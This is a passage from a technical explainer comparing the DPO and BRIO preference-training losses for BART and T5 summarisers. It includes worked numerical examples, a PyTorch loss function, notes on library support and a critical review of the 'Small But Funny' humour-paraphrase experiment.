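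They then trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written reference texts about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On CNN/DailyMail articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. All these models are decoder-only. DPO's early lead over PPO did not persist in the later comparisons that Lambert cites.

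### What each pair contributes

The gradient of the loss gives the direction and strength of each update:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[\nabla \log P(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log P(y_l \mid x)\bigr].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down. The reference model is frozen and has no gradient of its own, but it affects the strength of the push through $m$. With β at 0.1, the numbers look like this:

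| Winner's gain on the loser in log-probability since the start | Margin $m$ | Loss | $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO gives the most weight to pairs on which the model has moved in the wrong direction since training began, and almost none to pairs on which the winner has already gained a lot. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate, probably because a log-probability has no lower limit and training can keep lowering the loser's indefinitely.

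The loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so it can fall while both become less probable, which often happens in practice.

Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios and $m$ are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. This holds for any β, any output length and any pair, including those that the starting model ranks badly. Engineers can therefore test their code by checking the first loss. If it is not 0.693, the two copies are giving different probabilities for the same text, possibly because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

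### Choosing β and the reference model

A lower β permits larger changes. For the model to imply a 90% chance of the recorded choice, the margin must reach $\log 9$, or about 2.2. This requires the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's to grow by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$, which is 81 when β is 0.5 and about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1.

The change in the second figure is spread over many tokens, so the probability of each token changes much less. If both outputs have 60 tokens, training only has to multiply the probability of each token in the winner by about 1.2 and divide that of each token in the loser by the same factor.

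β also multiplies the gradient, which may seem to contradict its role as a brake. At the start, $\sigma(-m)$ is one half and the push has strength β/2, so a higher β gives a stronger first push. But the margin then grows faster and the push fades sooner.

Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in most experiments and 0.5 for the Reddit summaries, with batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Lambert notes that the best β depends on the model and the data, and that practitioners took some time to discover that DPO needs such low learning rates. These settings come from decoder-only models, so they are only a starting point for BART or T5.

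The reference model should ideally be the model that generated the preference pairs. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model on the preferred outputs with cross-entropy, then use it as both the starting point and the reference model. This makes the pairs more typical of what the reference model would generate. For a summariser, the obvious choice is the model after cross-entropy training on reference texts, which is also the starting point for BRIO.

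### One training step in BART or T5

The derivation treats a model purely as something that assigns a probability to an output given a source. It contains nothing about layers or attention, so it applies to encoder-decoder models without any change. Only the way the program computes the four log-probabilities is different:

1. The encoder reads the source. In a decoder-only model, the source and the output form one sequence, and the program has to leave the source's tokens out of the sum. In BART or T5, the source never enters the decoder, so this problem does not arise.
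2. The decoder receives the winner, shifted one place to the right behind a start marker. With teacher forcing, it predicts all the tokens in parallel, as in cross-entropy training but with the winner in place of the reference text. The decoder then processes the loser in the same way.
3. The program looks up the log-probability of each token that actually comes next, including the end marker. Outputs in a batch differ in length, so the shorter ones carry padding, and the program sets the contribution of the padding to zero.
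4. It adds up the remaining values to get one sequence log-probability for the winner and one for the loser, without dividing by length.
5. The frozen copy scores the same two outputs, or the program reads the scores from a file.
6. The program computes the margin and the loss, and the optimiser updates both the encoder and the decoder.

For example, a pair might have these log-probabilities partway through training:

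| | Frozen copy | Model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | −14.0 | −12.0 | +2.0 |
| Loser | −10.0 | −11.0 | −1.0 |

With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.3, so the loss is 0.554 and $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.43. The pair already counts as correctly ordered relative to the frozen copy, even though the model still gives the loser a higher probability than the winner.

Holding two models at once takes a lot of memory. Because the frozen copy never changes, a program can compute its scores once for the whole dataset and store two scores per pair. Lambert puts the saving in peak memory at 50%.

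The Python code below does the whole calculation and works with the standard BART and T5 classes in the Transformers library, which automatically shift the output to the right. Dropout should be off in both models.

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

def sequence_logprob(model, source, source_mask, output):
    # output holds token numbers, with -100 at padded positions
    logits = model(input_ids=source, attention_mask=source_mask,
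                   labels=output).logits
    real = output != -100
    tokens = output.masked_fill(~real, 0).unsqueeze(-1)
    logprobs = logits.log_softmax(-1).gather(-1, tokens).squeeze(-1)
    return (logprobs * real).sum(-1)

def dpo_loss(model, frozen, source, mask, winner, loser, beta=0.1):
    lead = (sequence_logprob(model, source, mask, winner)
            - sequence_logprob(model, source, mask, loser))
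    with torch.no_grad():
        start = (sequence_logprob(frozen, source, mask, winner)
                 - sequence_logprob(frozen, source, mask, loser))
    return -F.logsigmoid(beta * (lead - start)).mean()
```

This version runs the encoder twice on the same source, once for each output. A more efficient program would encode the source once and reuse the result.

### Library support

The best-known ready-made DPO trainer no longer works for encoder-decoder models. It is part of TRL, a library maintained by Hugging Face for training language models on preferences and rewards. According to the library's guide, *DPO Trainer*, the trainer supported only causal (decoder-only) language models as of August 2026, when version 1.10.0 was the latest stable release, which rules out BART and T5.

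Hugging Face's guide to the earlier version 0.7.4 required the trained model and the reference model to share an architecture, and listed encoder-decoder as one of the two options. In 2025, the guide still described a setting for adding special tokens to the source, "typically used for encoder-decoder models". By March 2026, Hugging Face had limited support to causal models.

In July 2026, Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* still listed an encoder-decoder setting, but that trainer is experimental and uses a different loss, based on single outputs marked good or bad. EasyDeL, another open-source training library, listed one for DPO at that time, and it can detect the architecture automatically if the user leaves the setting blank. A setting in a configuration file doesn't guarantee that training works, so anyone who relies on it should at least check that the first loss is 0.693. The alternatives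 are an old version of TRL, which may conflict with newer versions of other libraries, or a custom training loop around a loss function like the one above.

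## What the two objectives optimise and where they disagree

DPO and BRIO share a basic form. Each gives the winner and the loser a score, subtracts the loser's score from the winner's, and applies a penalty that shrinks as the difference $d$ grows:

$$L = \ell(d), \qquad d = s(y_w) - s(y_l).$$

For a single pair, they fill in the formula differently:

| Method | Score $s(y)$ | Penalty $\ell(d)$ |
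|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\,[\log P(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ | $\log(1+e^{-d})$ |
| BRIO | $\log P(y \mid x)\,/\,\lvert y\rvert^{\alpha}$ | $\max(0,\;\lambda - d)$ |

DPO's score includes a reference model, BRIO divides its score by length, and the two use different penalty functions. BRIO also compares a whole list of candidates and adds cross-entropy training. An engineer can change each of these five choices independently, and several other methods are different combinations of them.

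### With or without a reference model

DPO's loss depends on how far the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected outputs has moved from its value under the reference model, which here is the starting model. Suppose the starting model gave the rejected output a log-probability 15 higher than the preferred one. With β at 0.1, DPO's loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313 once that gap has shrunk to 5, although the rejected output is still about 150 times as probable as the preferred one. If the starting model instead favoured the preferred output by 15, the gap has to grow to 25 for the same reduction. BRIO's loss does not depend on the starting gap. For outputs of equal length, it reaches zero in the first case only after the preferred output has become more probable than the rejected one, and in the second case it is normally zero from the start.

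BRIO's scoring suits BART's beam search, which uses only the trained model's own probabilities. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object that DPO's reward does not match the probabilities used in generation. After DPO training of decoder-only chat models, the preferred output had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) repeats the point that rankings by reward and by average log-probability often conflict after DPO. The objection is stronger for a summariser that uses beam search than for a chatbot that samples its tokens, because sampling never compares two complete outputs.

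However, a model's own probability also reflects things unrelated to quality. A summary that names an official with a rare surname is less probable than one that says "he", even if readers prefer the name. BRIO trains the model to overcome this entire gap in probability. DPO subtracts the gap that existed at the start of training, so it rewards any increase in the better summary's probability relative to the other's.

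### Sums or averages

If a loss has no reference model, summing token log-probabilities puts a long preferred output at a disadvantage from the start. Meng and colleagues argue that the model then has to inflate the probability of long outputs in general, which can damage its writing.

DPO also sums token log-probabilities, but it largely avoids this handicap because both outputs start with a log-ratio of zero, whatever their length. Length still matters once training begins. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.05 raises the log-ratio by 1 for a 20-token preferred output and by 3 for a 60-token one, so the same change per token lowers DPO's loss more when the preferred output is long. BRIO with α = 1 divides the sum by length, so its score rises by 0.05 in both cases.

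### Logistic or hinge penalty

The two penalties are easiest to compare on the same scale, with the hinge margin set to 1. The steeper a penalty's slope, the more strongly training pushes the scores apart.

| Score difference $d$ | Logistic loss | Logistic slope | Hinge loss | Hinge slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

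Besides stopping abruptly, the hinge loss ignores the size of the majority when raters disagree, while the logistic loss reflects it. If 70% of raters prefer output A and 30% prefer output B, the logistic loss averaged over their choices is lowest when A leads by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. With a 99% majority, the best lead is 4.6. The average hinge loss is lowest at a lead of exactly 1 in both cases, and also with a 51% majority.

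This makes the logistic loss a natural match for human choices. A hinge is arguably a better match for ROUGE, whose choices never vary.

### Pairs or ranked lists

DPO has no counterpart to BRIO's growing margins, even when it trains on every pair from a list. Like BRIO, it also ignores how much better the critic rates one output than another. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this difference with LiPO-λ, which keeps DPO's scores and logistic penalty but multiplies each pair's loss by a weight. The weight grows with the gap in quality and with how much swapping the two outputs would change the top of the model's current ranking. For example, suppose one list has quality scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, another has 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and the model ranks both in the same order. The pair with the two highest scores then gets about 58 times as much weight in the first list as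 in the second.

Learning the order of the candidates also does not teach a model to write something better than them. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, applied a BRIO-type loss to decoder-only models and noted that a model can satisfy it by ranking poor summaries perfectly. They added a term that compares the quality of the model's new summary with that of the best candidate. DPO's loss has the same limitation because it also only compares the outputs it is given.

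### The cross-entropy term

DPO has no cross-entropy term, and its reference model does not replace one, because the winning and losing outputs can both still become less probable. BRIO computes its cross-entropy term on the reference text, so the term keeps training the model on the original task but does not directly stop the winner's probability from falling. Cross-entropy on the winner would do that, but it assumes the winner is good enough to imitate, which is doubtful when both outputs are poor.

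### Four related losses

SLiC, the family of losses that Google developed for encoder-decoder models, is close to BRIO. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* recommends a version that applies a hinge loss to the difference between the summed log-probabilities of one better and one worse candidate. Neither this version nor the list-wise option, which copies BRIO's growing margins, divides by length as BRIO does. To preserve the model's writing, SLiC can use either cross-entropy on the reference text or a KL penalty that compares the trained and starting models at each token of that text. Unlike DPO, the KL version computes a divergence explicitly.

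Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, adapted BRIO to chatbots. With $r_i$ as the reward of output $y_i$, $f$ as its average log-probability per token and $y_{\text{best}}$ as the output with the highest reward, their loss is

$$L_{\text{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i<r_j} \max\bigl(0,\; f(y_i)-f(y_j)\bigr) - \log P(y_{\text{best}} \mid x).$$

They removed the margins because tuning them took time and results were good without them. Without a margin, the ranking loss is zero even when the candidates' scores are tied. They also gave the ranking and cross-entropy terms equal weight, because ranking weights of 10 and 100 did worse in early trials.

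SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, starts from DPO instead. *RainbowPO* (2024) lists three differences from DPO: length normalisation, an added margin and no reference model. With δ as the margin,

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log P(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log P(y_l \mid x) - \delta\right).$$

SimPO's score is BRIO's score with α set to 1, multiplied by β. For a single pair, SimPO is therefore a version of BRIO with a logistic penalty and no cross-entropy, but with a much larger margin. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a δ of 0.5 to 1.5. With these settings, the gradient falls to half its maximum only when the preferred output's average log-probability per token is 0.2 to 0.75 higher than the other's. BRIO's margin in the worked examples below is 0.028 per token.

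Meng and colleagues describe contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) as DPO without the reference model and with cross-entropy on the preferred output. The table places these losses between DPO and BRIO. It also includes normalised SLiC, a later variant that uses DPO's score.

| Method | Score | Reference model in the score | Penalty | Comparisons | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Sum | Yes | Logistic | One pair, no margin | None |
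| CPO | Sum | No | Logistic | One pair, no margin | On the winner |
| SimPO | Average | No | Logistic | One pair, fixed margin | None |
| Normalised SLiC | Sum | Yes | Hinge | One pair, fixed margin | None |
| SLiC, recommended loss | Sum | No | Hinge | One pair, fixed margin | On the reference text, or a KL penalty |
| RRHF | Average | No | Hinge | All pairs in a list, no margin | On the best output |
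| BRIO | Sum divided by length to the power α | No | Hinge | All pairs in a list, margin grows with rank | On the reference text |

### From DPO to BRIO in five changes

In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues at Google (2023) described DPO as logistic regression on preference pairs and SLiC as almost a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that uses a hinge loss. They then gave SLiC the same reference-relative score as DPO and dropped its cross-entropy term, which made little difference to their results. This version is called normalised SLiC, where "normalised" refers to the reference model, not to length.

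Liu, Qin and colleagues place these methods in a general framework for ranked lists. They define the score of each output as $\beta \log (P/P_{\text{ref}})$ and prove three equivalences:

- For lists of two, a pairwise logistic loss on these scores is DPO.
- For lists of two, a pairwise hinge loss on these scores is normalised SLiC.
- For longer lists, the likelihood of the full ranking under the Plackett–Luce model gives the list version of DPO.

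The wider family, generalised preference optimisation, allows any penalty that is convex in the difference between reference-relative scores and slopes downwards at zero. Another member, IPO, uses a squared penalty that is lowest when the preferred output leads by a chosen amount, so it also reduces the lead when it exceeds that amount.

BRIO is outside this family, because its score contains no reference model. Getting from DPO to BRIO takes five changes:

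1. Replace the logistic penalty with a hinge. The loss becomes $\max(0,\, 1-d)$ on DPO's scores, which is normalised SLiC.
2. Remove the reference model from the score. This gives SLiC's simple ranking loss on summed log-probabilities, with a margin of $1/\beta$.
3. Divide each log-probability by the output's length to the power α, and choose a new margin λ on that scale.
4. Replace the single pair with all pairs from a ranked list, and multiply the margin by the gap in rank.
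5. Add cross-entropy on the reference text, with a weight on the ranking loss.

The size of the margin also matters. With β at 0.1, the hinge in the first change reaches zero only after the winner has gained 10 points of log-probability on the loser. Liu, Zhao and colleagues used a scale of 0.05, which raises the required gain to 20. The later form of BRIO with a factor of two requires a lead of only 0.69 between outputs of average length.

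If the reference model gives both outputs in a pair the same probability, its two terms cancel, so removing it doesn't change the loss for that pair. The further apart the reference model's two probabilities are, the more the reference-relative and reference-free losses differ.

### What the ideal model looks like

With perfect training and enough data, DPO leads to the model $P^*$ from the previous section, which multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. For any two outputs,

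$$\frac{P^*(y_w \mid x)}{P^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\; e^{[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)]/\beta}.$$

The formula does not guarantee that the better output is more probable. In the earlier example of three summaries with β at 1, the ideal model gave the adequate summary a probability of 38% and the good one 34%. The good summary had the higher reward but started at 10%, compared with 30% for the adequate one. It becomes the more probable of the two only if β is below $1/\log 3$, or about 0.91.

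DPO can reach its optimum and still leave a pair of outputs that BRIO would penalise. This is not an error under DPO's objective, because it trades reward against closeness to the starting model.

BRIO has no comparable formula for an ideal model. Liu and colleagues motivate it with a target distribution that gives most of the probability to the reference text and divides the rest among the candidates, with better candidates getting more. The target specifies the order of the candidates but not how much probability each should get. For example, if three candidates share 10%, they could get 5%, 3% and 2%, or 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%. Many models can bring the ranking loss to zero, and the cross-entropy term, the starting point and the length of training determine which one BRIO reaches.

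The hinge, rather than the missing reference model, is the obstacle to deriving the ranking loss from the maximisation of a hidden reward. If a bonus for varied output replaces the KL penalty, the same algebra as in DPO gives a reward of $\beta \log P$ plus a constant. But DPO's derivation also needs a model of choice in which the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B add up to 1. The logistic loss has this property, since $\sigma(d)+\sigma(-d)=1$. Converting the hinge loss $L$ to probabilities in the same way, as $e^{-L}$, gives 1 for a winner beyond the margin and a positive value for the opposite choice, so the total exceeds 1. The ranking loss also uses only the order of the rewards, not their size. The hinge causes the same problem in normalised SLiC, which uses DPO's scores but does not in general have DPO's ideal model as its optimum.

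The two rationales also imply different training pairs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that estimating $P^*$ works best with pairs drawn from $P^*$ itself, which is unavailable before training. They approximate it by sampling from the starting model and keeping each output with a probability that rises with its reward. BRIO is meant to improve the choice among beam search candidates, so its natural training pairs come from the model's own candidates.

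### Two pairs on which the losses disagree

The following examples use made-up log-probabilities, with β at 0.1 for DPO and α at 1 for BRIO. BRIO's margin is $\log 2 / 25 = 0.0277$, for an average output length of 25 tokens. *Small But Funny* (Ravi, Huber and colleagues, 2024) used a margin of this form in its experiment on humorous paraphrases.

In pair (a), training has been under way for some time:

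| | Tokens | Starting model | Model in training | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 20 | −20 | −18 | −0.90 |
| Loser | 30 | −21 | −24 | −0.80 |

BRIO's ranking loss treats the pair as wrongly ordered because the loser has the higher average. The loss is $0.0277 + 0.10 = 0.128$. Under DPO, the winner has gained 2 points and the loser has lost 3, so the difference between them has shifted 5 points in the winner's favour. Multiplying this by β gives a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474.

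In pair (b), training has not begun, so the trained model and the reference model are identical:

| | Tokens | Both models | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 20 | −16 | −0.80 |
| Loser | 30 | −27 | −0.90 |

The winner leads by 0.10 per token, more than BRIO's margin, so the pair adds nothing to the ranking loss or its gradient in the first update. DPO's loss is 0.693, as it is for every pair at the start, so DPO still trains the model to widen the lead, even though the winner is already about 60,000 times as probable as the loser. The winner's lead in total log-probability has to grow from 11 to 33 before DPO's implied probability of the recorded choice reaches 90%.

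Separating the reference model from length normalisation shows where the disagreement comes from. The entries are the winner's score minus the loser's, before multiplication by β:

| Score | Pair (a) | Pair (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability, sum | +6 | +11 |
| Model's own probability, average | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Change from the reference model, sum | +5 | 0 |
| Change from the reference model, average | +0.20 | 0 |

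In pair (a), only BRIO's combination scores the loser above the winner. Either summing the log-probabilities or adding a reference model would put the winner ahead. The zeros in pair (b) arise only because the reference model cancels the winner's existing lead.

Whether BRIO trains on a pair also depends on its settings. With the XSum values of 0.6 for α and 0.1 for λ, the winner in pair (a) outscores the loser by at least the margin, so the loss is zero. With the CNN/DailyMail exponent of 2, the longer loser in pair (b) scores higher than the winner, so BRIO does train on that pair.

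### What each method costs

DPO has a reputation as the more expensive method because it needs two models. Liu, Ding and Henao give this as one reason for preferring a BRIO-type loss. The count for one source text is closer than that suggests, assuming that the program encodes the source once per model and scores each output once:

| Set-up | Outputs scored by the trained model | Outputs scored by the frozen model |
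|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 2 | 2 |
| BRIO, one pair | 3 | 0 |
| DPO, all pairs from 16 candidates | 16 | 16 |
| BRIO, 16 candidates | 17 | 0 |

BRIO's extra output is the reference text, which the cross-entropy term uses. DPO's frozen model only runs forwards, while the trained model also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as a forward one. A single pair takes compute equivalent to 8 decoder forward passes under DPO and 9 under BRIO. With 16 candidates, DPO takes 64 and BRIO takes 51. DPO also needs one extra forward pass through the frozen encoder, which adds significant compute for long articles. If the frozen model's scores are stored, it doesn't have to run again after the first epoch, and DPO then takes less compute than BRIO in both cases.

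The second model, a frozen copy, adds only 1.6 gigabytes for BART, which has about 400 million parameters at four bytes each. Training with the common Adam optimiser also stores a gradient and two running averages for every parameter, so the model being trained already takes up 6.4 gigabytes, and the frozen copy adds 25% to that. The percentage is higher if the optimiser stores less. BRIO normally keeps intermediate results for all 17 outputs until the backward pass, while DPO keeps them for two outputs when training on one pair, so BRIO's full list may well need more memory than the frozen copy.

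Liu, Ding and Henao trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Switching the adapters off recovers the starting model, so even with their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, DPO would have needed extra passes through the starting model but no second copy in memory.

Generating the candidates can take as long as training on them. Yuan and colleagues report four to six hours on eight A100 processors for each stage. DPO does not necessarily avoid this work, because engineers often generate several outputs to find one useful pair. Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and kept the best and the worst.

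### Are the differences only cosmetic?

A sceptic could argue that all these losses do the same thing, which is to make winners more probable and losers less so. The gradients give this view some support. For one pair, the ranking part of every update has the form

$$a\,\nabla \log P(y_w \mid x) - b\,\nabla \log P(y_l \mid x).$$

In DPO, $a$ and $b$ both equal $\beta\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is DPO's margin. In BRIO, they equal $1/|y_w|^{\alpha}$ and $1/|y_l|^{\alpha}$ until the winner reaches the required lead, and zero afterwards. When the two outputs have equal length, BRIO's update is therefore either a multiple of DPO's or zero.

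Even in pair (a), where the two losses order the outputs differently, both raise the winner's probability and lower the loser's, with similar weights. DPO's weights are 0.038 for both outputs, and BRIO's are 0.050 for the winner and 0.033 for the loser.

The methods differ more in when they stop training on a pair. Suppose training changes every token's log-probability in pair (a) by the same amount, up for the winner and down for the loser. BRIO's ranking loss reaches zero after a change of about 0.064 per token, when DPO's updates still have about 80% of their earlier strength. In pair (b), BRIO's ranking loss is zero from the start, while DPO gives the pair half of its maximum weight. BART already ranked the best summary above the worst for about 55% of articles, so up to 55% of these best-worst pairs may contribute nothing to BRIO's first ranking updates, while DPO trains on all of them.

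No choice of β, λ or learning rate makes the two objectives equivalent, because BRIO's margin is fixed while DPO's reference model sets an offset that varies from pair to pair, and because BRIO's hinge gradient is zero once the margin is met while DPO's gradient only shrinks towards zero. The objectives are most alike early in training, on wrongly ordered pairs of similar length. Ravi and colleagues kept only pairs whose length ratio was between 0.8 and 1.2, which would exclude both worked examples. Length normalisation should therefore matter less in their experiment than the reference model, the shape of the penalty and BRIO's cross-entropy term.

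## The direct experiment: BART trained to write humorous paraphrases

*Small But Funny* is the only known study that trains the same encoder-decoder model with BRIO, with DPO, and with one after the other. Ravi and colleagues presented it at a computational linguistics conference in August 2024. It is about distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's output. The task is to rewrite a plain sentence to make it funny while keeping its meaning. Given "I am a stay at home mom", a BART model trained only to imitate the large model wrote that she was loving every minute of it. After DPO training, BART described a superhero "saving the world one diaper change at a time".

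Ravi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a small model learns humour better when it also gets feedback on its own attempts, and their results on that question are clear. The comparison between BRIO and DPO was a by-product. The differences between the two losses are much smaller, and the combined run also changed things other than the loss.

### Imitation, then feedback

The large model, or teacher, was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Ravi and colleagues took 12,000 sentences from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations in which one speaker talks about an emotional experience, and had Llama 2 write three humorous paraphrases of each. They then trained BART-large on these 36,000 examples with cross-entropy for 10 epochs.

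The feedback stage starts from this model:

1. BART writes six paraphrases of a sentence, using diverse beam search or random sampling.
2. A program selects two that differ strongly in wording.
3. Llama 2, now acting as the critic, reads both and picks the better one. Its instructions are to consider how humorous and human-like each paraphrase sounds and whether it stays true to the original.
4. The program keeps the pair for training only if the two lengths are close, with a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2.
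5. BART trains on the remaining pairs with BRIO or DPO.

Ravi and colleagues used the same critic feedback for both losses. For BRIO, they used the later version of the loss, which has a factor of two, and kept the cross-entropy term.

They gave BRIO only one pair per sentence, though, instead of a ranked list of 16 candidates, because they thought the critic's biases were harder to control when it had to rank many outputs. This removes the growing margins, one of BRIO's five differences from DPO, and leaves far fewer comparisons per source than in summarisation. Choosing outputs for their different wording also doesn't guarantee that one is much funnier than the other.

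Ravi and colleagues compared five versions of BART, all of which had gone through the first 10 epochs of imitation:

| Model | Further training | Source of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | More cross-entropy | Teacher |
| Winners only | Cross-entropy on the winner of each pair | BART |
| BRIO | 10 epochs of BRIO | BART |
| DPO | 10 epochs of DPO | BART |
| BRIO, then DPO | 10 epochs of BRIO, then 10 of DPO | Teacher for BRIO, BART for DPO |

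The imitation model is a better baseline than the ones in the original BRIO experiments because it also received further training. The winners-only model helps separate the benefit of training on good examples from the benefit of comparing them with worse ones.

### Win-or-tie rates

The main measure is the percentage of test sentences on which a judge considers BART's paraphrase at least as good as Llama 2's. Because ties count in BART's favour, a student exactly as good as its teacher would score somewhat above 50%. BART generated its test outputs using beam search with width 5, and Llama 2 and GPT-4 each judged them. Ravi and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to reduce the effect of order.

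They tested the models on 1,000 sentences from EmpatheticDialogues and on 500 from SAMSum, a set of messenger-style chats that played no part in training:

| Model | EmpatheticDialogues, GPT-4 | EmpatheticDialogues, Llama 2 | SAMSum, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 | 28 | 34 |
| Winners only | 35 | 36 | – |
| BRIO | 48 | 53 | 42 |
| DPO | 52 | 60 | 47 |
| BRIO, then DPO | 56 | 65 | 49 |

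Training on the winners alone gained 5 to 8 points over imitation. BRIO and DPO gained another 13 to 24 points, so most of the benefit came from comparing the winner with the loser.

DPO beat BRIO on both test sets, and the combined model scored highest on both. Ravi and colleagues describe DPO's lead over BRIO as 4 to 6 points, but in their table it is 4 points under GPT-4 and 7 under Llama 2. They also describe the combined model as 4 to 6 points better than either loss alone. Its lead over DPO fits that range, at 4 and 5 points, but its lead over BRIO is 8 and 12.

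The gains shrank on SAMSum. With Llama 2 as the judge, BRIO's lead over imitation fell from 25 points to 8, and DPO's fell from 32 to 13. Much of what BART learned from feedback therefore seems specific to the kind of sentence it had trained on. The combined model led DPO by only 2 points on SAMSum, and Ravi and colleagues say that combining the two objectives needs further investigation.

### How much could be chance?

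The paper gives no error bars, but a rough calculation is easy. If two models have win-or-tie rates $p$ and $q$ on $n$ test sentences each, and the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

With both rates near 50%, this is about 2.2 points for 1,000 sentences and 3.2 points for 500. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction:

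| Comparison | Test set and judge | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO minus BRIO | EmpatheticDialogues, GPT-4 | 4 | −0.4 to 8.4 |
| DPO minus BRIO | EmpatheticDialogues, Llama 2 | 7 | 2.6 to 11.4 |
| DPO minus BRIO | SAMSum, Llama 2 | 5 | −1.2 to 11.2 |
| Combined minus DPO | EmpatheticDialogues, GPT-4 | 4 | −0.4 to 8.4 |
| Combined minus DPO | EmpatheticDialogues, Llama 2 | 5 | 0.6 to 9.4 |
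| Combined minus DPO | SAMSum, Llama 2 | 2 | −4.2 to 8.2 |

These intervals are probably too wide, because the models answered the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference between models on each question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being easier for every model. If two models' results had a correlation of 0.3 across sentences, for instance, the standard error for 1,000 sentences would fall from 2.2 to 1.9 points. That would put DPO's 4-point lead under GPT-4 just outside the range of chance. We can't calculate the actual correlation from the published averages.

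In another respect, the intervals are too narrow, because they account for the choice of test sentences but not for random variation between training runs. Ravi and colleagues report a single figure for each model, and a second run of BRIO or DPO with a different random seed might have scored a few points higher or lower. In their experiment on data size, the imitation model trained on all 36,000 examples scores 30 under Llama 2, compared with 28 in the main results. They don't explain the difference, which is half DPO's lead over BRIO under GPT-4.

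The gains over imitation on EmpatheticDialogues are far too large to be sampling error. DPO probably does outperform BRIO for these particular models, since it did better in all three comparisons, although two of them use the same outputs. The advantage of the combined model over DPO is less certain.

### What else changed in the combined run

Even if the combined model is better than the DPO model, the experiment doesn't show that using two losses caused the improvement. The combined model trained for 20 epochs after imitation, and the DPO model trained for 10. Ravi and colleagues didn't run DPO for 20 epochs, so 10 more epochs of DPO might have produced the same improvement.

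The combined run also used different data. Each of its BRIO pairs consisted of two paraphrases that Llama 2 wrote and then ranked, whereas the BRIO-only model had trained on pairs of BART's own paraphrases. The combined model therefore saw a second set of preference pairs, with winners that were probably funnier than anything BART could write at that stage. Ravi and colleagues describe this use of BRIO as supervision rather than feedback. It might be closest to a better form of imitation, in which BART learns which of Llama 2's jokes are good.

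The combined model's BRIO stage was therefore a different training run from the one that produced the BRIO-only model. Ravi and colleagues don't report its result separately, so it is impossible to tell how much of the combined model's score BART had already reached before DPO began. They also don't say whether the DPO pairs came from the model after imitation or after BRIO. If the pairs came from the model after BRIO, the critic would have judged new outputs from an improved student, which can help regardless of the loss.

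They also did not try the reverse order, DPO followed by BRIO. A second objective could help in principle, for example if BRIO corrected pairs that DPO leaves in the wrong order. Testing this would need at least three more models: one trained with DPO for 20 epochs, one with BRIO on the teacher's pairs alone, and one with the order reversed.

The simpler comparison, BRIO against DPO, has fewer problems because both methods used the same student model, number of epochs and source of pairs. But the paper doesn't give β or the learning rate for DPO, or the weight on BRIO's ranking loss. In summarisation, changing that weight alone had taken BRIO from slightly better than its starting model to much better. DPO's lead of 4 to 7 points could therefore come from settings that happened to suit it.

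The number of epochs may also have suited DPO better than BRIO. BART could have met BRIO's margin on many pairs well before the tenth epoch. The cross-entropy term would then have caused most of the change in the model, pulling it back towards imitation, while DPO was still training on every pair. This is a guess, as Ravi and colleagues don't report the losses over time, but it would also explain why BRIO gained so much from new pairs in a further experiment.

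### One model as teacher, critic and judge

Llama 2 wrote the examples, chose the winners and then judged the results. Ravi and colleagues checked its judgements by having some members of their team rate 100 pairs of paraphrases without knowing which model had written each one. They tried two ways of using Llama 2 as a judge. In the first, it scored each paraphrase separately, based on how well it predicted a sentence presenting the paraphrase as the funny version of the original. In the second, it read both paraphrases and chose one.

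| Method | Agreement on humour | Agreement on meaning | Choice changes with order | Longer output chosen against human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 57% | 47% | 0% | 25% |
| Direct choice | 76% | 59% | 15% | 20% |

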